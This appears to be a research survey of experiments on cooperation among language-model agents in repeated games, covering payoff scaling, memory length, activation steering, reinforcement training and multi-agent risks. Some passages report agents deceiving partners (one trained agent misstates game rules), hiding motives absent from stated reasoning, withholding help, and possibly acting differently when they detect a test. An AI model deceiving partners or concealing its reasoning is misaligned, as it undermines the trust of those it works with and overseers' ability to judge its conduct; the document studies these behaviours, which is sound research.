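Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged. For example, the threshold for grim trigger, (T − R) / (T − P), is a ratio, so it is the same whether payoffs are in cents or thousands of dollars. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, used this fact to build a test in which theory predicts that scaling has no effect.

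Two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects in a criminal interrogation. The payoffs were penalties to minimize: 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The team scaled the penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages. They also told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish. Five models played 10,000 games in all.

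The first two columns of figures show each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten payoff scales. The last two show how many percentage points higher its cooperation rate was when it was told it was cooperative than when it was told it was selfish.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, penalties of at most 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
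| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Chance would rarely produce ranges this wide for any of the models. Gemini still cooperated more than GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude and Qwen at every scale, and its lowest rate (68.2 per cent) was just above GPT-5.4 Nano's highest (68.0). Grok, however, was the least cooperative of the five at one scale and the most cooperative at another.

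A model might reasonably respond to scale if its choices depended on something besides the penalties, such as a fixed moral weight on cooperation. Such a model should defect more as the numbers grow, because defecting saves at least 2 penalty points at the basic scale but at least 2,000 at the largest. Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano instead defected less as the numbers grew. The largest changes came at small scales, where the prompt contained fractions, but the experiment can't separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of how it is written.

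The persona results are even harder to reconcile with a simple cooperative tendency. With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so with larger penalties too. This may be because the game was presented as an interrogation, in which a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police by confessing. If so, the models understood the instruction differently from the experimenters, and their disposition need not have changed.

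Language affected how much the models cooperated and how much their cooperation varied with scale. Within each model, the range of cooperation across scales was about twice as wide in some languages as in others, and it was widest in English for four of the five models. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward, so comparisons with those languages do not isolate the effect of language.

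Han and colleagues also found that in all five models, a model's own previous move predicted its next move better than its partner's previous move did. In Qwen, cooperation by the partner even made cooperation slightly less likely. These results seem to weaken the case for calling the models conditional cooperators, but the estimates combine games with both personas. If a model always cooperated under one persona and always defected under the other, its previous move would predict its next one even though it reacted to nothing in the game. Qwen's very large persona effect makes this a serious possibility.

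### How much of the past the agent can see

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many earlier rounds an agent could see, from none to 80. Copies of seven open models played four games, each up to 500 rounds long, with a 99 per cent chance of another round. The team ran each setting three times and told the models to aim for long-term rewards. The next table shows cooperation rates for selected combinations of model and game.

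| Game | Model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 21% |
| Public goods | GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 4% |
| Trust game | Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 0% | 51% | 10% |

Liu and colleagues report that longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations. That count includes every combination in which cooperation did not stay at or above 95 per cent, even if it hardly changed. For example, Mistral's cooperation in the trust game was 38 per cent with two rounds of history and 35 per cent with 80 rounds.

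In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated with copies of themselves in practically every round once they could see at least one earlier round. But this did not carry over to other games. In the public goods game, cooperation by GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five, fell to 4 per cent when it could see a long history.

The content of the history mattered as well as its length. In the trust game, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. All five models tested this way cooperated much more. An agent that saw 80 rounds usually cooperated less than an opponent that saw only two. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout.

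An agent can cooperate less even when its disposition has not changed. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever it can see no defection by its partner, and the partner defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. If the agent sees only the last two rounds, it cooperates 98 per cent of the time. If it sees the last 80, it cooperates only 45 per cent of the time, because each mistake stays visible for longer. Someone who deploys an agent with a long record of past dealings should therefore not expect the cooperation rate from a test with a short one.

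Whether a model reasons before moving can affect its cooperation as much as what it remembers. With 80 rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round when it answered immediately and in 6.9 per cent of rounds when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose this example from the game in which reasoning made the greatest difference to that model, so it does not show how large the effect usually is.

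### Similar averages from different rules

Two populations can have the same cooperation rate but follow different rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each choice applied to all of a player's neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector earned 10 against a cooperator, and every other outcome earned the player nothing. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the moves Green and Brown to make the game harder to recognise.

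The researchers first ran nine open models on a grid of 625 players and chose Llama 4 for the main analysis because its average cooperation was closest to the human average. The match in averages is therefore partly a result of selection. Llama 4 also reproduced the early fall and later levelling-off in human cooperation, a pattern the researchers examined more closely.

On the grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points between individuals. The model's agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard deviation of only 7 points. After an agent cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's by an average of 39 percentage points, given the same share of cooperating neighbours. After an agent defected, it responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people.

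The narrow spread is a defect in a model meant to stand in for a human population, but it is more favourable as evidence of a disposition, because copies of one model that share a disposition should behave alike. The difference in rules is a greater problem for inferring a disposition from an average, because an agent that matches the human cooperation rate may react quite differently from humans when its neighbours change their behaviour.

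Copies of a model do not always behave alike, even with identical prompts. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, ran 250 games with the open model Mixtral 8x7B at a low temperature. Even against an opponent that never defected, the model defected in more than 60 per cent of rounds in some games and hardly at all in others. Small random differences early in a game may have affected the rest of it, since each move becomes part of the next prompt. The average cooperation rate across these games would be moderate, but few of the games were close to that average.

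### The case against another round of Prisoner's Dilemma

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems, doubts that more experiments of this kind will help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that cooperation in such games can't justify confidence about advanced agents in real settings. The essay gives five main reasons:

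- The games are too simple to generalise from, while in more complex ones it is hard to tell cooperativeness from general reasoning ability.
- Irrelevant changes in framing can alter a model's behaviour.
- Classic games probably appear in the training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them.
- Current models are not very strategic, and an agent that pursues its goals badly may cooperate by mistake.
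- Models may recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

The 2026 experiments have most clearly weakened the claim that models lack strategic competence. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro defected in the last round, and models in ContractSim withheld payments, which shows that these models can pursue their own payoff. The Foundation's warning still applies to some models, such as those that kept cooperating when cooperation had no joint benefit. Treating their cooperation as evidence of good intentions would give the false reassurance that the essay describes.

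ContractSim also partly addresses the complaint about simplicity. Its contracts are much more complex than a two-move game, but its rule-based agents still provide a clear standard for judging the models. Framing remains a problem, because the story around the contract changed how often Claude broke it.

Evidence on framing now supports the Foundation's argument more strongly than when the Foundation made it, because even changes in layout and units had a large effect on how much some models cooperated. Models' familiarity with the game also remains a problem, even when the moves have neutral labels.

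Recognition of tests is the least examined of the five. None of the experiments described so far compared a model's play in an obvious game with its behaviour in an equivalent task that it believed was real. Such a comparison would be especially useful for models that cooperate through the last round, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may think its reputation is at stake even then.

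### Measuring separate properties

The Foundation proposes breaking cooperative behaviour down into the properties that produce it. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcomes of interactions and, separately, how strongly a given agent has it. The essay lists 27 properties in five groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism, wanting to end up ahead of others, how much future rewards count |
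| Understanding itself and others | Predicting other agents' responses, judging who is trustworthy, assumptions about strangers |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping commitments at a cost, deception, use of threats |
| Norms | Following norms, punishing those who break them |
| Strategic behaviour | Pursuing goals consistently, finding outcomes that benefit everyone, exploitability |

The effects of each property depend on the agent's other properties and on its task, so the list does not sort properties into good and bad. For example, skill at predicting others could help an agent build trust or exploit it.

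The approach could explain results that a cooperation rate alone does not. Suppose an agent keeps defecting against tit for tat. It may care little about future points, it may have mistaken its partner for a constant defector, or it may want to finish ahead, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. To test the first, researchers could offer the agent a choice between fewer points now and more points later, with no partner involved. To test the second, they could ask it to predict its partner's next move. To test the third, they could let it choose between two outcomes that give it the same score but give its partner different ones.

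However, framing can also affect separate tests of dispositions such as altruism and patience. A model that plays differently when the payoffs are reduced to fractions may also seem more or less altruistic after that change. The Foundation's answer is to measure each property in many different tasks, which is easier when the tasks are small. That should help, provided the tasks also vary in layout, units and language.

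It is also unclear how the properties combine. The Foundation acknowledges that past analyses could become obsolete if researchers have defined a key property badly or overlooked one. It therefore still sees a use for simulated scenarios to test predictions. Researchers could measure the properties of several agents, predict how each pair will fare in a new scenario, and then run it. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that they had measured stable dispositions.

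The Foundation's argument is strongest against experiments that report a single cooperation rate. Researchers can still use the Prisoner's Dilemma to isolate some of the listed properties, such as exploitability, if they choose the opponents well.

### Beliefs that researchers can track inside a model

Voudouris and colleagues stress that researchers can measure a disposition without looking inside the system. Looking inside may still reveal why the same model behaves differently in different settings. In their study of one DeepSeek reasoning model playing against five fixed opponents, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube traced the model's beliefs about its opponent as it reasoned.

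The researchers measured the agent's belief and its preferred move after every sentence of its reasoning. Changes in the belief predicted later changes in the preferred move better than the reverse. The belief settled a median of 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning when the opponent always defected, and 88 per cent when the opponent played tit for tat. The preferred move typically settled near the very end, whatever the opponent.

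The model tended to cooperate when it correctly identified a tit-for-tat partner and defected when it mistook that partner for a constant defector. Its rule for responding to each type of partner may therefore be more stable than its moves. If so, a prompt that made the partner easier to identify could increase cooperation without changing the model's values.

The researchers also examined the model's internal activity with a method that estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to produce. In one round against tit for tat, "exploit" and related words appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model wrote about exploitation. In 74 per cent of all rounds, such words appeared in the readout but never in the written reasoning. The criterion was lenient, because a word counted if it ranked among the top twenty candidates at any point in the round. Still, the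 result suggests that a model's stated reasons may not be a full account of its motives. The team did not alter these internal states, so the readouts do not prove that thoughts of exploitation caused any defection.

### Features that change the rate of defection

Chojnacki did alter the internal states of several small models. He used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. To steer the model, he added a multiple of one feature to its internal state as it processed the prompt:

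new state = old state + *w* × feature

A positive *w* strengthens the concept and a negative *w* suppresses it. Chojnacki prompted for a move in round 4, with Green meaning cooperation and Blue meaning defection. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the three earlier rounds have 4³ = 64 possible histories, and Chojnacki tested all of them.

Without steering, the small open model Gemma 2B defected with an average probability of 55 per cent. Adding a feature linked to the idea of sacrifice lowered the probability to 22 per cent, and subtracting it raised the probability to 69 per cent. Another feature, linked to negotiating in good faith, reduced average defection by 28 percentage points.

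These figures do not yet show that he had found the source of a cooperative disposition. He screened 2,339 features in Gemma 2B and highlighted some with unusually large effects. Features for the words "green" and "blue" also strongly changed the moves, just by making one answer more likely. The effect of the sacrifice feature did not grow steadily with *w*. Too much steering can also make a model answer with a word that is not a move.

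An average over all histories also doesn't show how the model responds to its partner. Across the 64 histories, tit for tat would defect in 50 per cent, grim trigger in 87.5 per cent, and tit for two tats in 25 per cent. The steered model defects in 22 per cent, which is close to tit for two tats, a strategy that punishes repeated defection. But an agent that defected at random 22 per cent of the time, whatever its partner did, would match the steered model's average exactly, and a partner could exploit that agent indefinitely.

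## How training and competition shape cooperative dispositions

Training changes the model itself, whereas steering lasts only while someone applies it, and an owner can delete an instruction such as the ban on breaches in ContractSim. When two agents each learn from their own score in a repeated dilemma, they usually end up defecting on each other, even in games where they could have learned to cooperate. Competition between agents that have finished training favours cooperation more often, because agents that provoke each other score badly.

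### Why separate learners end up defecting

Reinforcement learning makes a choice more likely if it earned more than the agent's average, and less likely if it earned less. Suppose two agents each cooperate half the time, whatever the other does. Cooperating then earns 1.5 points a round on average and defecting earns 3, so training makes both agents defect more. Once they cooperate only 10 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 0.3 and defecting 1.4, so the push towards defection continues. Each shift towards defection raises an agent's own score a little and lowers its partner's by more, but neither agent's reward includes the partner's loss, so their average score falls from 2.25 points a round to 1.

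Repetition can stop this slide only if the partner already reciprocates strongly. If the partner cooperates with probability *p* after cooperation and *q* after defection, steady cooperation earns 3*p* points a round in a long game and steady defection earns 1 + 4*q*. Against tit for tat, cooperation earns 3 points a round and defection earns 1. Against a friendly model that cooperates 95 per cent of the time after cooperation and 80 per cent of the time after defection, cooperation earns 2.85 and defection earns 4.2. The partner of a model that starts out friendly can therefore learn to defect. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, so learning stops.

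Agents that learn from their own scores can end up defecting against each other, as researchers first saw in small neural networks in the 1990s. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same in open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Copies of a model played ten rounds against each other and learned from their own scores. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves labelled A and B, every model's score started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell to it during training. The ten-round limit does not seem to be the cause, because games of random length gave the same result.

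The models also learned to be greedy in a new game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins. In each round a coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. Neither knows who has the higher value until they exchange messages. If the player with the higher value always takes all the coins, each player averages 50 points a round. If both demand all the coins, the coins are split equally and each player averages 27.5. The trained agents reported their values truthfully and then each demanded all the coins.

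### Changing the reward or the training partner

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined points. In Trust-and-Split, this produced almost perfect cooperation between agents trained in the same way, but a greedy agent could exploit them. Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a third method, Advantage Alignment, which rewards an agent for helping its partner when the agent itself has been doing well. The table gives average points per round.

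| Training reward | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Both players' total | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Ordinary training credits a move with its advantage, which is how much better the agent did from that round on than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

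credit = A₁ + βγ × A₂ × H

A₁ is the agent's own advantage, A₂ is its partner's, and H is the sum of the agent's advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds weighted most. The constants β and γ were 0.5 and 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose cooperating now gives A₁ = −1 and A₂ = 3. If the agent has done well so far (H = 2), the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 1.7, and training reinforces cooperation. If it has done badly (H = −2), the credit is −3.7, and training discourages cooperation. The agent learns to return good treatment and to withhold help after bad treatment.

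The choice of training partners mattered too. The agent played half of its games against its current self and half against an earlier version. Without the earlier versions, training in a related game about dividing hats, books and balls collapsed into greedy play. But every run still ended in greedy play when the researchers kept the earlier versions and removed the extra term.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment played much like tit for tat, losing only the first round to an opponent that always defected. A new agent trained only to maximize its own score learned to cooperate when its opponent was a fixed Advantage Alignment agent. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, the same training taught the new agent to misstate the rules that decided who valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false explanation.

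The method is not yet reliable. In each of the two division games, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, which lowered the average in the table to 41.6, compared with about 46 for the successful runs. All the successful agents came from one model family, and three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. The agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points while the cooperators earned 37.1. Piche and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game, so their results do not show whether reciprocity learned in one game carries over to another.

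### Rewarding moral choices

A designer can also reward the moral quality of a move. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with a small Google model, Gemma 2, which saw only the previous round. The payoffs were the usual ones, except that defecting on a cooperator earned 4. The main training opponents were tit for tat and a second model that was also learning. With tit for tat, the four rewards had these effects:

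- **Its own payoff.** The model learned to defect almost always.
- **A penalty of 3 for defecting on a partner that had just cooperated.** It almost never broke this rule. In later tests it mostly defected after a defection.
- **The sum of both players' payoffs.** It learned to cooperate, and in later tests did so whatever its partner had done.
- **Its own payoff together with the penalty.** It cooperated about half the time overall, but avoided defecting on a cooperator.

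The first result needs explaining because steady cooperation earns a higher payoff than steady defection against tit for tat. It probably occurred because training scored each move only by the payoff from that round, so defection was not penalized for the retaliation that followed. Training with a reciprocating partner can produce cooperation only if the learner's reward includes later rounds.

The third result follows from the payoffs. Cooperating raises the joint total by 2 points whether the partner cooperates (6 instead of 4) or defects (4 instead of 2). An agent rewarded for the total therefore does best by cooperating unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The penalty allows retaliation. It also differs from niceness, because it permits a defection in the first round but forbids grim trigger's endless punishment of a partner that has returned to cooperation.

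Moral rewards could partly undo selfish training. Halfway through training, Tennant and colleagues stopped rewarding the model for its own payoff and instead used either the penalty or the players' combined payoff. The model's cooperation recovered, though not fully by the end of training. In later tests, these models played much like those trained on moral rewards from the start.

### Whether moral training carries over

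Tennant and colleagues tested the models on four other two-move games, with the moves renamed. The model trained with the penalty still rarely defected on a cooperator. The model trained on the joint total kept cooperating even in a game where mutual defection earned each player 4 points and mutual cooperation only 1, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total.

Even the first model may have learned something shallower than a norm. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two move names used in training, the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked worse. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect, so the models had evidently tied part of their behaviour to the names and positions of the moves. *MoralReason* (2025) also objects that the test games resemble the training game too closely to prove that a moral framework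 generalised.

*Pedagogical Games* offers stronger evidence of transfer. Fine-tuning a model on purely numerical games with moral rewards cut harmful actions by up to 35 per cent in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only when the training used repeated public goods games and the environment's complexity suited the model's ability. Training on two-player reciprocity games did not transfer, which is evidence against relying on the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to teach cooperation in general.

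Designers can also train agents on examples of the behaviour they want. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates the best moves for a selfish player and a moral player in a turn-based Prisoner's Dilemma, then fine-tunes GPT-4o to imitate each. This gives the designer direct control over the target behaviour, but the examples came from a single game.

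### Reasoning and cooperation

Most current models learn to reason at length before they answer. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested whether this makes models less cooperative. They gave four pairs of models 100 trials each in one-off games. The table shows how many times each model cooperated.

| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
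|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 and 16 | 96 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 and 3 | 100 and 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 and 0 | 23 and 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100 and 96 | 99 and 93 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, while Claude cooperated almost as much with reasoning as without it. *CoopEval* found that some newer models defected in one-off games whether or not they reasoned, so the absence of reasoning does not guarantee cooperation.

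The table also doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, since GPT-4o and o1 differ in both. Only with Claude 3.7 did the researchers switch reasoning on and off in a single model, and its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by only 4 points with reasoning on. Reasoning can have a large effect without any new training, however. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o work through a public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96 to 33 per cent. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the method may have pushed it towards defection.

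Defecting earns the most in a one-off game, so a model that reasons its way to defection may simply be better at finding that move. Repeated games are a fairer test of whether reasoning leads to worse outcomes. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent could contribute up to 20 tokens and join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

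Four models without reasoning training contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave 5 or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4, and its agents gave 5 or fewer in 69 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3, although it had mostly defected in Li and Shirado's one-off games. Repeated play and the option of sanctions may explain why it cooperated more here.

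More reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. But at high effort its agents earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. They punished more often, relative to how often they rewarded, than any other model's agents. The high-effort figures come from one run, so the trend is tentative. In a later version of their paper on rational and moral preferences, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found o3-mini closer to payoff-maximising play than GPT-4o, which they considered excessively cooperative.

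Together, the studies show that reasoning often lowers cooperation in older models when defection is advantageous. They do not isolate reasoning training as the cause, which would require comparing two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

### Unwilling or unable

A model that fails to help may be unwilling or may not know how. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these causes in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents kept their own copy of any piece they sent, and all were told to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asked for missing pieces, answered requests and submitted finished tasks completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

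The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. A shortfall when requests are automatic suggests that agents fail to share, while a shortfall when answers are automatic shows that they fail to ask for what they need or to submit finished work. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's total.

| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
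| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared answers readily but did its own work poorly. The model o3 did its own work well once it received answers, but rarely supplied them. A small bonus for each truthful answer improved models like o3, which suggests that they were already able to share without it. Their written reasoning also contained explicit decisions to withhold answers. They may have done so because they treated the task as a contest. Selfishness in the usual sense does not explain it, since withholding earned them nothing.

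The case of o3-mini is less clear. In the normal condition it answered about 95 per cent of requests, but with automatic requests its output fell from 50 to 17 per cent. An agent that was unwilling to share should have refused in both conditions. The automatic system asked every holder for every missing piece in every round, so the number of messages may have caused part of the drop.

In the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, performed best, and GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, performed worst. The study therefore does not show that reasoning training makes models unhelpful. Across the eight models, a general measure of capability was almost uncorrelated with performance (0.16).

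### Selection among written strategies

Even if training doesn't change a model's dispositions, users may copy the agents that earn the most. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of selection in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. For each prompt style, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o turned all of them into code. The aggressive strategies typically opened by defecting. The others usually opened by cooperating and then played something close to tit for tat.

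Each simulation began with 12 players, and every pair played 1,000 rounds. A player chosen with probability proportional to its score was then copied over another picked at random. This repeated until only one attitude was left. The table shows the percentage of simulations in which the aggressive attitude was the one left, based on 100 simulations per setting. If scores had made no difference, this would have happened in about 33 per cent of simulations that started with equal numbers of each attitude and 67 per cent of those that started with an aggressive majority. In the games with noise, each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped.

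| Model and prompt | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, game told as a story | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

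From an equal start without noise, aggression did much worse than chance. Noise usually helped it. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because noise makes deliberate defections harder to tell from accidental ones. Judging by their payoff figures, noise can also help by bringing the attitudes' scores closer together, which leaves more to luck. After self-criticism and with noise, Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies scored within 0.03 points a round of each other against every type of opponent, and aggression won 37 per cent of the time, close to chance.

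### Four Chinese laboratories

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) applied the same method to models from four Chinese developers, with 500 simulations per setting. The first three numeric columns show how often aggressive strategies took over from an equal start without noise. The last column shows how often a model's aggressive strategies cooperated with its cooperative ones under the direct prompt.

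| Model | Direct prompt | Story | Self-criticism | Cooperation by aggressive strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 13% | 16% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 14% | 12% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 18% | 13% | 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 21% | 23% | 32% |

With the direct prompt, DeepSeek and GLM had significantly more takeovers than Qwen and Kimi. Four Western models tested in earlier work by the same author ranged from 2 to 14 per cent, and the Chinese and Western groups both averaged 5 per cent. The results therefore give no reason to treat Chinese models as a bloc. But the split between the two pairs depends on the prompt, since Kimi had more takeovers than DeepSeek when the game was told as a story.

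A low takeover rate is also a poor measure of how cooperative a model is. Under the direct prompt, all four models' cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round. Qwen's takeover rate was low mostly because its aggressive strategies never cooperated with anyone, so they earned only about 1 point a round and lost.

Zúñiga Bolívar attributes the differences to each laboratory's training data, reward model and safety objectives. The study cannot test this because it compares one finished model per laboratory, and those models differ in all three respects as well as in size and design. Zúñiga Bolívar had a single model convert all the strategies into code, to rule out differences in coding skill. When another model converted a tenth of them again, the takeover rates under the direct prompt changed by at most 4 points. This makes it more likely that the strategies themselves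 differ, but does not show why the models wrote them. Affonso's results are also a reason not to assume that a developer has a fixed effect, since cooperation fell across successive small OpenAI models and rose across Google's Flash models. Experiments like Tennant's and Piche's, which change one part of a single model's training, can identify a cause.

### When nice strategies spread

Axelrod's two conditions for niceness, that the future matters and that partners return cooperation, also apply to selection among language models. In *CoopEval*, selection raised cooperation between repeated partners but reduced it in one-off games. Players must also be able to direct their retaliation at the defector. When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o and o1 agents in a ten-round public goods game, o1 contributed less and earned more than its GPT-4o partners. Yet groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points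 on average, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 agents. Selection would therefore have spread free-riding if it copied the top earner within a mixed group, but cooperation if it copied the top-earning group.

Willis and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o under the direct prompt show how many cooperative partners are enough. The table gives average points per round in games without noise.

| Strategy | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
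|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

In a large population of these two types, aggression scores higher only if more than about 78 per cent of players are aggressive. In the simulations that began with eight aggressive players out of 12, all three attitudes started with almost identical total scores. This explains why aggression won 66 per cent of those simulations, about what chance would give.

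Aggressive strategies beat cooperative ones head-to-head, by 2.09 to 1.55, so users who chose agents by matches won rather than points scored would make aggressive agents more common.

Noise can remove the advantage of niceness or reverse it. With noise and equal starting numbers, aggressive strategies took over in 44 per cent of simulations for Qwen3-Max and 42 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro under the direct prompt, above the 33 per cent expected by chance. For Kimi's strategies after self-criticism, the figure was 25 per cent. Luck also matters when there are few players. Without noise, Qwen's cooperative strategies earned three times as much with each other as its aggressive strategies earned with anyone, yet the aggressive strategies still took over in 19 per cent of simulations when they started with eight of the 12 players.

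## When a cooperative disposition makes an AI system safer

A cooperative agent is usually good for its partners, but that does not show that it makes AI systems safer for people in general. The argument that cooperation improves safety has four premises. First, AI agents will deal with each other repeatedly while pursuing partly different goals. Second, when they fail to cooperate, people can suffer serious harm even if every agent serves its own user faithfully. Third, the outcome depends on what agents tend to do as well as what they can do. Fourth, developers can measure and shape those tendencies.

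### Repeated dealings between agents with different goals

Most people still use AI one to one, with an assistant that has little reason to work against them. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects this to change as agents acting for different people and firms start dealing with each other. Pricing is an early example. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Two airlines on the same route respond to each other's fares for years, so each has to consider how the other will react.

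The best objection is that many dealings will happen only once, or on a platform that enforces the terms. An agent that buys a lamp from a stranger has little use for forgiveness if the marketplace refunds undelivered orders. This limits the argument to parties who keep meeting, such as suppliers, competitors and neighbours who share a resource, but their dealings make up a large part of economic life.

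### Harm from agents that serve their users

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that each do the best they can for their own user earn 1 point each, when they could have earned 3 each by cooperating. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This serves the user, but if everyone had such an assistant, nobody could get a table.

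Hammond and colleagues also describe GovSim, a test in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. The most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time.

The evidence for serious harm is still limited, because it comes mostly from simulations with older models. AI could also reduce conflict by finding settlements that people overlook, monitoring agreements or mediating. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge these benefits but mostly leave them aside. They argue that greater ability doesn't remove the incentive to take advantage of others, and may help agents act on it.

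### Disposition as well as ability

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides unusually direct evidence that equally able models can behave differently. In the study, each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee and give up a reward of 0.35 for doing its own work.

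Suppose the fee is 0.10, so that helping costs the agent 0.45. If helping makes the team succeed, the success is worth 1 in total. An agent entitled to 40 per cent of that value receives 0.40, so helping leaves it 0.05 worse off, although the pair is 0.55 better off.

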